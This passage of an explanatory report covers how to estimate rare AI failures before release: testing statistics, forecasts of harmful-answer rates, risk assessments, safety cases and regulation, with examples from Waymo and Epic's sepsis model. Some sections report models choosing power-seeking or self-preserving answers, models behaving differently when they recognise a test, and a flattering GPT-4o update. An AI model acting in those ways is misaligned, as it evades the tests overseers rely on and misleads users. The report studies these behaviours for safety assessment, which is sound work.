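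They also simulated hiring, using 20 language models to score real CVs. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, however. In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person. The applicants who found jobs did better when every firm used the same model, because they had several offers to choose from. Firms did best with the newest models, even though those models made more similar mistakes than a random selection of models did, so accuracy mattered more than diversity in this test.

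### One fix for every copy

Uniformity also lets a company correct a problem in every copy at once. When a human taxi driver learns how to cope with a blackout, the lesson doesn't automatically reach other drivers, but a robotaxi company can change how its whole fleet behaves with one update. After the power cut, Waymo set up a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer confirmation requests, and an alert for sudden rises in requests. The advantage is greatest for harm that accumulates slowly. If a popular assistant gives the wrong answer about a pair of medicines, one correction protects everyone who asks later, whereas if people used a thousand unrelated assistants, each company would have to find its own mistakes.

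A fix can be sent to every copy only after somebody notices the fault and traces its cause. That is easier with a hundred cars blocking a main road than with a slightly worse ranking that every employer uses, which is why Kleinberg and Raghavan warn that the losses from monoculture could go unnoticed. The copies also have to be able to receive the fix. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update within about 80 minutes, but many computers that had already crashed couldn't download a correction, and technicians had to repair them by hand. A robotaxi that has stopped because it lost its connection can't download one either. A developer that lets others download and modify its model can publish a corrected version but can't make anybody install it. Even when a developer can update every copy within an hour, a faulty update can break them all just as quickly.

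A fix may also cover only the trigger that exposed the weakness. In July 2026, Waymo cars blocked streets in San Francisco after running out of charge in holiday traffic (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). On 18 November, several more got stuck on flooded streets during a storm (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Software for recognising a blackout would not have helped in either case. Waymo had reduced the number of cars on the road before the November storm (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). That precaution limits how many cars can fail together, even if nobody knows which fault they share.

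## What testing before release can and cannot show about rare failures

Developers would rather find a shared fault before release, but testing can miss a rare one. If a system fails on one in a million questions, a test of 10,000 independent questions has a 99% chance of finding no failures. This chance is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the failure rate and n is the number of questions.

The same formula gives the most that a clean test can establish. A high failure rate would make a clean result unlikely, so the tester can rule it out. By convention, researchers rule out any rate that would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives satisfies

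(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

A tester who sees no failures in n trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a one-in-a-million fault escapes the test |
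|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 99% |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 90% |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 37% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 5% |

A system that gives no dangerous answers in a test of 10,000 questions could still have a failure rate 300 times higher than one in a million. At that rate, a company that handles a billion questions a day would give out 300,000 dangerous answers daily.

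Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. If a pharmacist spent one minute checking each answer, that would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. An automated grader is faster but makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags one good answer in a thousand, people still have to check 3,000 false alarms. If it misses half of the dangerous answers, three million trials with no failure detected show only that the rate is below two in a million.

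If the system fails in one of the n trials, the bound rises to about 4.7/n. Correcting the fault doesn't restore the old bound, because the corrected system is a different system that hasn't been tested yet.

Medical researchers use the rule because drug trials are also too small to reveal rare side effects. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and drug companies now apply it under regulatory requirements. The rule also works for subgroups, which matters when some people face more risk than others. If 1% of the assistant's users take several prescription medicines, and the test matches real use, only 30,000 of the three million trials concern those users. The bound for them is one in 10,000, a hundred times weaker than the bound for all users.

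The result is an upper limit, not an estimate. Regulators also use the rule in their guidance to assign a frequency to side effects found only after a drug goes on sale, which can make these effects look more common than they are.

### Test mileage for self-driving cars

The best-known use of this arithmetic in AI is in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research organisation RAND. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. By the rule of three, they would have to travel 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

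Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers would be harder. If their death rate were 20% below the human rate, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate was lower. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. More common failures are far easier to test for. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate was no higher.

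By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel. The total was just over 220 million at the end of March (Waymo, 2026), so it grows by about 50 million miles a quarter and has probably passed 275 million since. At the 2013 rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 95% standard, and Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to find a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes. The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, or about three instead of 58.

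Waymo drove these miles while running a taxi service, so Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion, that no company could drive far enough before release to establish how often its cars cause deaths, has held up. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because splitting them would leave too few per version for statistical tests. The pooled record is good evidence about the service so far, but it includes hardly any miles driven with an update released last week.

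Kalra and Paddock recommended simulations, tests of chosen scenarios and pilot studies as supplements. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. A set of hard cases like this can reveal more than millions of uneventful miles. However, it covers only the ways in which humans crash, so it misses failures specific to automated cars, such as blocking a junction while waiting for a reply from a remote worker.

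### Forecasting the worst query

People who test language models can measure how likely a bad answer was even when it did not occur, which is an advantage over people who test cars. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, used these probabilities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test.

A chatbot's answers are partly random, so the same query can produce a refusal thousands of times and then a harmful answer. An ordinary test runs each query once and records a pass or a fail. Jones and colleagues instead measured each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries might have probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion, yet both would almost certainly pass a single try. Measuring even a tiny probability takes little compute for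 one particular answer, because a language model calculates a probability for each successive piece of text and the tester can multiply these together. In most of the experiments, they therefore tracked a single harmful sentence for each topic.

Much of the risk comes from the few worst queries, so the next step is to rank queries by elicitation probability. The top 1% have probabilities above some threshold, the top 0.1% above a higher one, and so on. In a deployment of 100,000 queries, the worst one will typically lie near the threshold for the top 0.001%. A test of 1,000 queries reaches only as far as the top 0.1%, so the higher thresholds have to be forecast.

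To do this, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The logarithms are natural. For a probability between 0 and 1, −log p runs from infinity down to 0, and the second logarithm spreads those values over the whole number line, with riskier queries scoring higher. If ψ is the threshold score for the top 1/n of queries, then for large n they expect a straight line:

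log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here a is negative. They find a and b by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test, extend it to the n they care about, and convert the resulting score back into a probability.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. The largest values from many different distributions tend toward one of three patterns. In the Gumbel pattern, the logarithm of the share of values above a given level falls in a straight line once the level is high enough. Jones and colleagues argue that elicitation scores should follow this pattern, by analogy with the way language models improve with more training. This argument is loose, and the accuracy of the forecasts is better evidence for the line.

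In an invented example with two measured points instead of ten, the top 1% of queries have a probability of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% have a probability of at least one in 10,000.

| Share of queries | Threshold probability p | −ln p | Score ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 0.000001 (measured) | 13.8 | −2.63 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.0001 (measured) | 9.2 | −2.22 |
| Top 0.01% | about 0.002 (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 |
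| Top 0.001% | about 0.017 (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the score by about 0.41, which shrinks −ln p by a third. If a tester put each of 1,000 such queries to the model once, the chance of seeing a bad answer would be about 0.02%. In a deployment of 100,000 queries, the worst query alone would have a 1.7% chance of producing a bad answer. If the same line holds for all 100,000, the chance of at least one bad answer would be about 12%. Jones and colleagues also found in their data that the overall risk could be high even though no single query was very dangerous.

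The researchers tested the method on 19 chemical and biological substances. For each substance, another model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out dangerous information. The researchers used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability that any single query would elicit that information in a deployment of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler baseline, which fits a log-normal distribution to all the test queries, was too low 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they make a model look safer than it is.

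The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of more than a thousand on average. Many of these larger errors involved tiny probabilities, where confusing one in a trillion with one in a billion makes little practical difference. The average absolute gap between forecast and truth was below 0.02.

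The method also worked on behaviour nobody was trying to provoke. A model wrote 100,000 *system prompts*, the standing instructions a company uses to adapt a chatbot to its product. Jones and colleagues forecast how likely the riskiest prompt was to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. This test is closer to an accident than one in which someone requests a chemical weapon, but Jones and colleagues warn that multiple-choice answers may not match what a model does in an open conversation.

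The rule of three assumes nothing about how risk varies from one query to another, which is why it needs so many trials. The forecast needs far fewer because it extrapolates along a straight line instead. Since that line depends on only ten queries, chance variation in the test set can shift it, as Jones and colleagues point out. In the invented example, the top 0.1% of a 1,000-query test is a single query. If that query's probability had been 3 in 100,000 instead of 10 in 100,000, the forecast for the top 0.001% would have dropped from 0.017 to 0.003. A small test may also contain no queries from the part of the curve where the line holds.

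Jones and colleagues checked forecasts at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, because simulating billions of queries would cost too much. They expect the trend to continue at larger scales, and it may. But a billion queries a day is about four orders of magnitude more than the 90,000 in their largest check, and nobody can check the trend at that scale until the system is in use.

### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe copy

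Tracking one harmful sentence misses every other wording of the same harmful answer. Counting them all requires sampling thousands of responses to each query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of responses needed by using *importance sampling*, an established technique for estimating the probability of rare events.

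They begin by making an unsafe version of the model. They record its internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, take the average difference, and add that difference back in while the model runs, which makes harmful answers common. They then collect answers from the unsafe version, and a judge model marks the harmful ones. Each harmful answer gets a weight:

weight = (probability that the original model gives this answer) ÷ (probability that the unsafe version gives it)

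Harmless answers count as zero. The average over all answers is an estimate of how often the original model would respond harmfully. Suppose half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and those harmful answers have an average weight of 1 in 5,000. The original model's estimated rate is then 0.5 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

If the unsafe version differs too much from the original model, a few huge weights can dominate the average. Angell and colleagues limit this by blending the two models, or by letting the unsafe version write only the opening words. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a rate near one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer.

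They also showed that trying each request only once can be misleading. They put 313 openly harmful requests to five fairly small models, without using any tricks to get around safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, it produced at least one harmful answer for 74% of them. Qwen2.5-7B also scored 1.6% on a single try but reached 64% with repeated tries, so the quick test missed a difference in how safe the two models would be under heavy use.

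Small changes in wording also mattered a great deal. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more dangerous. Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated one-in-a-million chance of responding harmfully to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance for the worst paraphrase. The 10,000 ordinary samples they used as a check are too few to confirm the lower figure, but enough to check the higher one. If wording matters as much for harmless questions, a developer who tests one phrasing of a question about two medicines learns little about how the model will respond to other phrasings.

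Estimates from 30% of the paraphrases accurately predicted the worst cases among the other 70%. This was an easier task than the one Jones and colleagues attempted, because the unseen set was only about twice as large as the sample and consisted of rewordings of the same requests. The two methods work well together because importance sampling can supply better elicitation probabilities for the forecast.

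Importance sampling in this form requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so an outside auditor cannot use it on a closed model unless the company cooperates. The method also depends on a judge that makes mistakes. Angell and colleagues tested only single questions and models that answer without a separate reasoning stage.

### Problems that more samples do not solve

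These figures apply only to the kinds of cases in the test. Suppose 0.1% of the assistant's real questions come with a photo of a handwritten prescription, and none of the three million clean trials do. The assistant could misread every one of those photos, and so fail on one in a thousand real questions, and the test result would be the same.

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. They suggest building test sets from past usage or small beta tests. That helps, but they acknowledge that people may use a model in new settings as its abilities grow, and attackers change their queries in response to the model.

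Waymo's safety record has the same limitation. Its comparison with human drivers covers surface streets in five urban areas where it rarely snows, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars use only roads mapped in advance. A low crash rate on those streets is weak evidence about safety on freeways. Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its freeway rides nationwide after repeated incidents in construction zones.

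A clean trial is also evidence only about the harms that the grader looks for. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a drug trial that reports no serious side effects to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for them. OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o partly because none of them measured it. The forecasting methods have the same weakness, since someone has to name a behaviour before estimating its probability.

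Developers can also search for prompts that cause failures, and they sometimes find behaviour nobody expected. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and can miss common ones by trying the wrong kinds of prompts. Some harms can't be seen in any single answer. If a hiring tool scores applicants from one region slightly too low, each score may look reasonable, and only a comparison of thousands of them will reveal the difference.

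Long conversations are hard to test because there are so many possible ones. If a user had ten plausible replies at each turn, twenty turns would allow 10²⁰ conversations. Testers also have to supply the user's side, but paid testers seldom keep a conversation going for weeks, and a simulated user may not respond as a person in distress would. Yet long conversations can account for most of the exposure, as they did for the people in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals*.

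Angell and colleagues outline a way to extend importance sampling to conversations with many turns, but the weights from each turn are multiplied together. If each turn's weight could be either 2 or ½, the combined weight after twenty turns could range from about a millionth to about a million, so a handful of conversations would largely determine the estimate.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Test prompts often contain clues, such as an oddly tidy scenario or a company that doesn't exist, and a model's behaviour can come to depend on them. If developers train a model on prompts that resemble safety tests, it may become more careful with those prompts than with ordinary ones, without any intention to deceive. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish between tests and real use, which makes good results before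 release harder to trust.

Suppose a model never fails when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of them. Then only 30,000 of three million trials without a failure are evidence about its behaviour in use, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. If it recognises every test, no number of trials will show how often it fails in use. In practice, nobody knows what percentage of tests a model recognises. Models sometimes write that they seem to be in a test, but a model that doesn't write this may still be responding to clues that it is being tested. Testers can make their prompts harder to tell apart from real ones, for instance by reusing real conversations, which also makes the tests more like real use, but they can't be sure they have removed every clue.

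## How a pre-deployment risk assessment is done

No test can rule out every rare failure, so a company has to decide whether to release an AI system based on incomplete evidence. A pre-deployment risk assessment is a structured way to make that decision. Assessors work out what could go wrong, how likely and how serious it would be, and what the company could do about it, and then somebody decides whether to go ahead.

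This example, including its figures, is invented to show each step. A company plans to release a health-advice assistant to ten million users. Its assessors are examining the hazard that the assistant might wrongly tell people they can suddenly stop taking a medicine. This is dangerous with some medicines. For instance, a person who suddenly stops taking an epilepsy drug may have seizures.

### From the system to a scenario

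The assessors begin by describing the system and how people will use it. The company intends the assistant to give adults general information about medicines. The company can also foresee that people will ask whether to stop a drug that makes them feel sick, that parents will ask about their children's medicines, and that some users will ask at night because no pharmacy is open. The usual mistake is to describe only the use that the company intends.

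The assessors next list hazards, which might include wrong doses, missed interactions and false reassurance about chest pain. People tend to list the hazards that are already widely discussed. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, try to counter this by making assessors go through a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its connections to the outside world and the areas of life it could affect. For each item, the assessors ask what harm would become possible if that item alone reached its highest plausible level. They look for harm from incompetence, such as wrong advice about a medicine, and also for harm from competence, which could occur if an assistant were so good that its users stopped calling their pharmacist.

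A *scenario* then connects the hazard to the harm:

1. A user asks about stopping a medicine.
2. The medicine is one that is dangerous to stop suddenly.
3. The assistant says that stopping is fine.
4. The user stops without asking anyone else.
5. The user ends up in hospital or dies.

Companies often leave out the later steps. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found that most published risk estimates for AI measure only what a model can do. An accuracy score of 99.5% on questions about medicines is useful for the third step, but the company can't work out from it how many people will end up in hospital.

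### Estimating the harm and setting a limit

The assessors give each step a range, because a single number would suggest that they know more than they do.

| Step (invented figures) | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Questions a year about stopping a medicine | 2 million | 6 million |
| Share about medicines that are dangerous to stop suddenly | 5% | 15% |
| Share of those questions that get a wrong answer | 0.1% | 1% |
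| Share of those users who act on it without asking anyone else | 5% | 20% |
| Share of those users who suffer a serious injury | 2% | 10% |
| Serious injuries a year, multiplying each column | 0.1 | 180 |

Suppose the assessors are 90% confident in each range. The true total is unlikely to be near 0.1 or 180, because all five guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, and each factor follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the ranges combine like this:

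w = ln(high ÷ low) for each factor

w for the total = √(w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + w₄² + w₅²)

The five values of w are about 1.1, 1.1, 2.3, 1.4 and 1.6, which combine to 3.5. The top of the total's range is therefore e^3.5, or about 33, times the bottom. The range centres on 4.2, the geometric mean of 0.1 and 180, so it runs from about 0.7 to 24 serious injuries a year.

The usual mistake at this point is to assume that the factors are independent. People who can't get a doctor's appointment may be more likely to act on the assistant's answer and more likely to come to harm, which would raise the top of the range back towards 180. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that five factors form ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten factors form 45. Most current models of AI risk assume that no pairs are correlated, and modellers can rarely justify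 this.

The company also needs a limit to compare the estimate with. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) calls this limit the *risk tolerance*, a level of risk that an organisation, regulator or society accepts in advance. Managers who wait for the results will be tempted to choose a limit that the product already meets. The company's board decided before the assessment to accept at most one serious injury a year, even at the top of the 90% range. No calculation can show that this is the right limit. Some aviation standards allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, according to Wisakanto and colleagues, but Touzet and colleagues leave the choice for AI to policymakers because it depends on what a society values.

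### Safeguards, residual risk and the decision

The top of the range, 24 injuries a year, is far above the limit, so the assistant needs safeguards. The company first changes the design so that when a user asks about stopping a medicine, the software checks a list of medicines that are dangerous to stop suddenly. If the medicine is on the list, the software tells the user to speak to the prescriber first. The assessors expect this to prevent 80–95% of the wrong answers. They don't expect it to prevent all of them, because some users will misspell a name or send a blurred photo. A second model then checks the answers and catches 30–70% of the remaining mistakes. The company also puts a warning at the bottom of the screen. The assessors give it no credit because they have no evidence that people read it, although companies often count such warnings as safeguards.

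*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after the safeguards. Combining the ranges as before gives 0.03 to 1.3 serious injuries a year, so the top of the range is still slightly above the limit. This range assumes that the checking model works separately from the assistant. If both run on the same base model, the checker may make the same mistakes as the assistant and catch nothing, in which case the range is 0.06 to 2.8. Counting two safeguards as independent when they share a weakness is a common way to underestimate residual risk.

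The company decides to release the assistant to three million people instead of ten million. The top of the range falls to 0.4 injuries a year, or 0.8 if the checker doesn't work, so the decision doesn't depend on the checker. But each user's risk is the same as it would have been with ten million users, and the company would need a separate limit on risk per person to protect individuals. Decisions often go wrong because the company has already announced a launch date, or because the person deciding is also responsible for meeting it.

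Finally, the company records who decided, what evidence they used, who disagreed and what would lead it to reopen the decision. Here the triggers are a new base model, a launch in another language, growth beyond three million users, or an audit that finds more than one wrong answer per 1,000 questions about the listed medicines. Injuries alone would be a poor trigger, because even at a true rate of one a year, the first year could easily pass without any. Records like this are useless if nobody opens them again, a problem a safety engineer was already complaining about in 2008 under the name "shelf-ware" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*).

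### Probabilistic risk assessment

The example is a small *probabilistic risk assessment*, a method that engineers developed for nuclear power and aerospace. The table shows one path through an *event tree*, which starts with an event and branches at each point where things could go well or badly. A full tree would also include the users who do call a pharmacist.

A *fault tree* works backwards from an unwanted event to its possible causes. For wrong advice about a dangerous medicine, it might look like this:

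wrong advice reaches the user = (assistant has a fact wrong OR misreads the medicine's name) AND lookup misses it AND checker misses it

For small, independent probabilities, OR means adding and AND means multiplying. Suppose the assistant has a fact wrong in 0.2% of cases and misreads the name in 0.1%, the lookup misses 10% of errors, and the checker misses 50%. The result is 0.3% × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1.5 wrong answers per 10,000 questions. However, the lookup can't find a medicine if the assistant gives it the wrong name. If it misses every misread name, the result rises to 6 per 10,000. Drawing the tree makes this kind of shared cause easier to spot.

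The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 was the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree, according to Jackson and colleagues. The main objection to using them for AI is that engineers must know the possible failures in advance. A power station has pumps and valves with known failure rates, but a language model has no separate part that handles epilepsy drugs, and its behaviour can change with the next update. The probabilities in the trees may therefore be guesses, even though they are presented as measurements.

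Wisakanto and colleagues estimate probability and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the assumptions and uncertainty behind each estimate. They would rather cover many hazards roughly than a few precisely, which they describe as preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question". Broad bands avoid false precision, but the total still leaves out any hazard that nobody has listed.

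Building the model is useful even before anyone trusts its numbers, because it shows where evidence is missing, as Jackson and colleagues also argue. In the example, the share of wrong answers has the widest range. If the AI answered 3,000 representative test questions about dangerous medicines without a wrong answer, that share would probably be below 0.1%, by the rule of three. Experience with such models for AI is still limited. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and report that the field has no agreed "state of the art".

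### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry first formally used safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues, and industries from aviation to healthcare later adopted them.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For the health assistant, these could be:

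| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Objective | At most one serious injury a year, even at the top of the 90% range |
| Argument | The lookup prevents most wrong answers, and the limited release keeps the risk acceptable even if the checker fails |
| Evidence | Test results, the risk estimates, and records showing that pharmacists keep the list up to date |
| Scope | This version, in English, for up to three million adults |

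Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models may argue that a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Once that is no longer true, they have to argue that their safeguards work or that the model would not use its abilities to cause one.

A safety case has to show that a system meets its objectives, while a risk assessment is supposed to look for everything that might go wrong, so a safety case does not replace a risk assessment. Touzet and colleagues therefore recommend using the results of risk models as evidence in safety cases.

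The main criticism of safety cases is that people who set out to argue that a product is safe usually succeed. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", meaning a document that merely approves a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think AI developers risk this because they tend to write safety cases at the end of development and rely on tests that found nothing wrong. They contrast this with aerospace, where the case for an aircraft rests on engineering decisions throughout its design as well as on test flights. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt goes further, arguing that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases.

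Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence. Engineers start it during design, use it to change the product, and keep it up to date until the product is retired. That would prevent many of the problems, but the people who write the safety case would still have an interest in its conclusion. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that they can also make the argument easier by narrowing its scope. The table above covers only adults, although the company knows that parents will ask about their children. An outside reviewer is more likely to object to that than someone who wants the product to launch.

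### Epic's sepsis model

Hospitals learned the value of outside review from a tool that predicts sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released the tool in 2018. It gave each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals used it.

Epic reported an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The model raised alerts for 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12%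 of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff had to examine about eight patients to find one case. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified only 183 whom doctors had failed to treat in time. Tech Brew (2021) misread the AUC when it reported that the model was "only correct 63% of the time".

This failure was common enough that a check of a few thousand hospital stays would have revealed it, so the statistical limits of testing were not to blame. The problem was what Epic had chosen to measure. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and counted its start as the moment when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised, but hospitals needed an earlier warning. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the 2021 study, said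 that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. An internal reviewer who accepted Epic's definition could have repeated every calculation without finding the problem.

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the study appeared, according to Becker's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The study therefore can't have prompted the redesign, though it may have influenced it. The new version came out in August 2022. It uses an international consensus definition of sepsis, and each hospital can adjust it using its own records.

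*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions across 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, with each version's alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Original version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, lowest and highest of the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
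| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

Epic's own estimate for the new version was 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the outside results broadly agreed with the company's. The new version performed better than the old one at all four health systems, but hospitals still need to check it locally before installing it. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a threshold that suits one hospital could miss many patients at another. At Michigan, the study also had to exclude 30% of sepsis cases because those patients met the criteria within an hour of arriving, before they had a blood count, and the model is unreliable without one. The results may also slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because alerts could have led doctors to order the antibiotics and cultures that the study used to identify sepsis. However, the researchers found no rise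 in recorded sepsis after the new version was introduced.

In 2021, MedCity News reported that hospitals largely had to do this checking themselves because the FDA had not reviewed many of the prediction models they used. In May 2026, another company, Bayesian Health, received the first FDA clearance for an AI system that continuously monitors patients for sepsis, according to Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*.

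### What is required and who can stop a release

Few of the current rules and promises give an outsider the power to stop an AI system before its release.

| Rule or promise | Is it binding? | Who checks? | Who can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9 of the EU AI Act | Yes, for high-risk systems, once the duty applies | Usually the provider; an outside body for some products, including many medical devices | The provider, or the outside body where one is required; national authorities can order a withdrawal later |
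| Safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice | No, but it is the standard way to show compliance with binding duties | The company, outside evaluators with some exceptions, and the European Commission | The company; the Commission can seek restrictions or a withdrawal later |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | No | The company | The company |
| Companies' frontier safety frameworks | Mostly promises, though California and New York now require large developers to have them | Mainly the company | The company |
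| Tests by the UK and US government institutes | No | The institutes | The company |

Article 9 requires providers to manage risk throughout a system's life. The European Commission's *Article 9* page sets out safeguards in an order that the health-assistant example roughly followed: remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those that remain, and give users information and training. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the law sets no number, and in most cases the provider makes the first judgement. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the rule in the original proposal unworkable and recommended letting providers consider costs and benefits. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes reading the final version through the British principle of "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires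 a company to keep adding safeguards until the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. Under that reading, the health-assistant company could not stop just because it had met its own limit.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a safety chapter for the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies that sign it promise to set criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to proceed, according to the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They must assess the risks before they release a model in the EU and before any significant update. CSET considers this far stricter than current industry practice. Signing is voluntary, but ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) calls it the default way to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories must also use independent outside evaluators. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia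 article, lists two exceptions: the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or the company can't find a qualified evaluator.

NIST's framework helps organisations identify, measure and manage risks, and leaves them to choose how much risk to accept. Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), classes it as enterprise risk management, which companies use to handle their own risks. She argues that risk regulation in general assumes people will adopt a technology, copes badly with harms that are hard to count, and can present policy choices as technical ones. The health-assistant example has all three problems. Nobody asked whether people should get this advice from software, the assessors counted only physical injuries, and the limit of one injury a year is a policy choice.

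The companies' own frameworks give them even more discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI 25% on showing in advance that its safeguards would be sufficient. OpenAI's framework lists possible ways to test safeguards but doesn't commit the company to using them, and an internal advisory group judges whether the safeguards are good enough. The government institutes are independent but, as Hilbert points out, have no power over a release.

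These arrangements also focus on extreme events. California's law defines catastrophic risk in terms of events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, according to Jackson and colleagues. If a health assistant killed 100 people in separate incidents over a year, none would come near that threshold. Article 9 could cover such harm, but only if the assistant counts as high-risk. A specialised assistant that the law treats as a medical device might qualify, but a general chatbot that answers the same questions might not.

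### Whether assessments change release decisions

There is little public evidence that assessments change release decisions. Companies mostly publish assessments of models they go on to release, so the public seldom learns when an assessment delayed or stopped a model. A favourable published assessment could mean that the company fixed every problem it found, or that it would have released the model whatever the result.

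Nuclear power and aviation became much safer after they made risk modelling central to their work, and Touzet and colleagues think the modelling is part of the reason. But those industries also have regulators who can refuse a licence and investigators who study every serious accident, so we can't tell from their record what an assessment achieves when the company itself decides whether to deploy.

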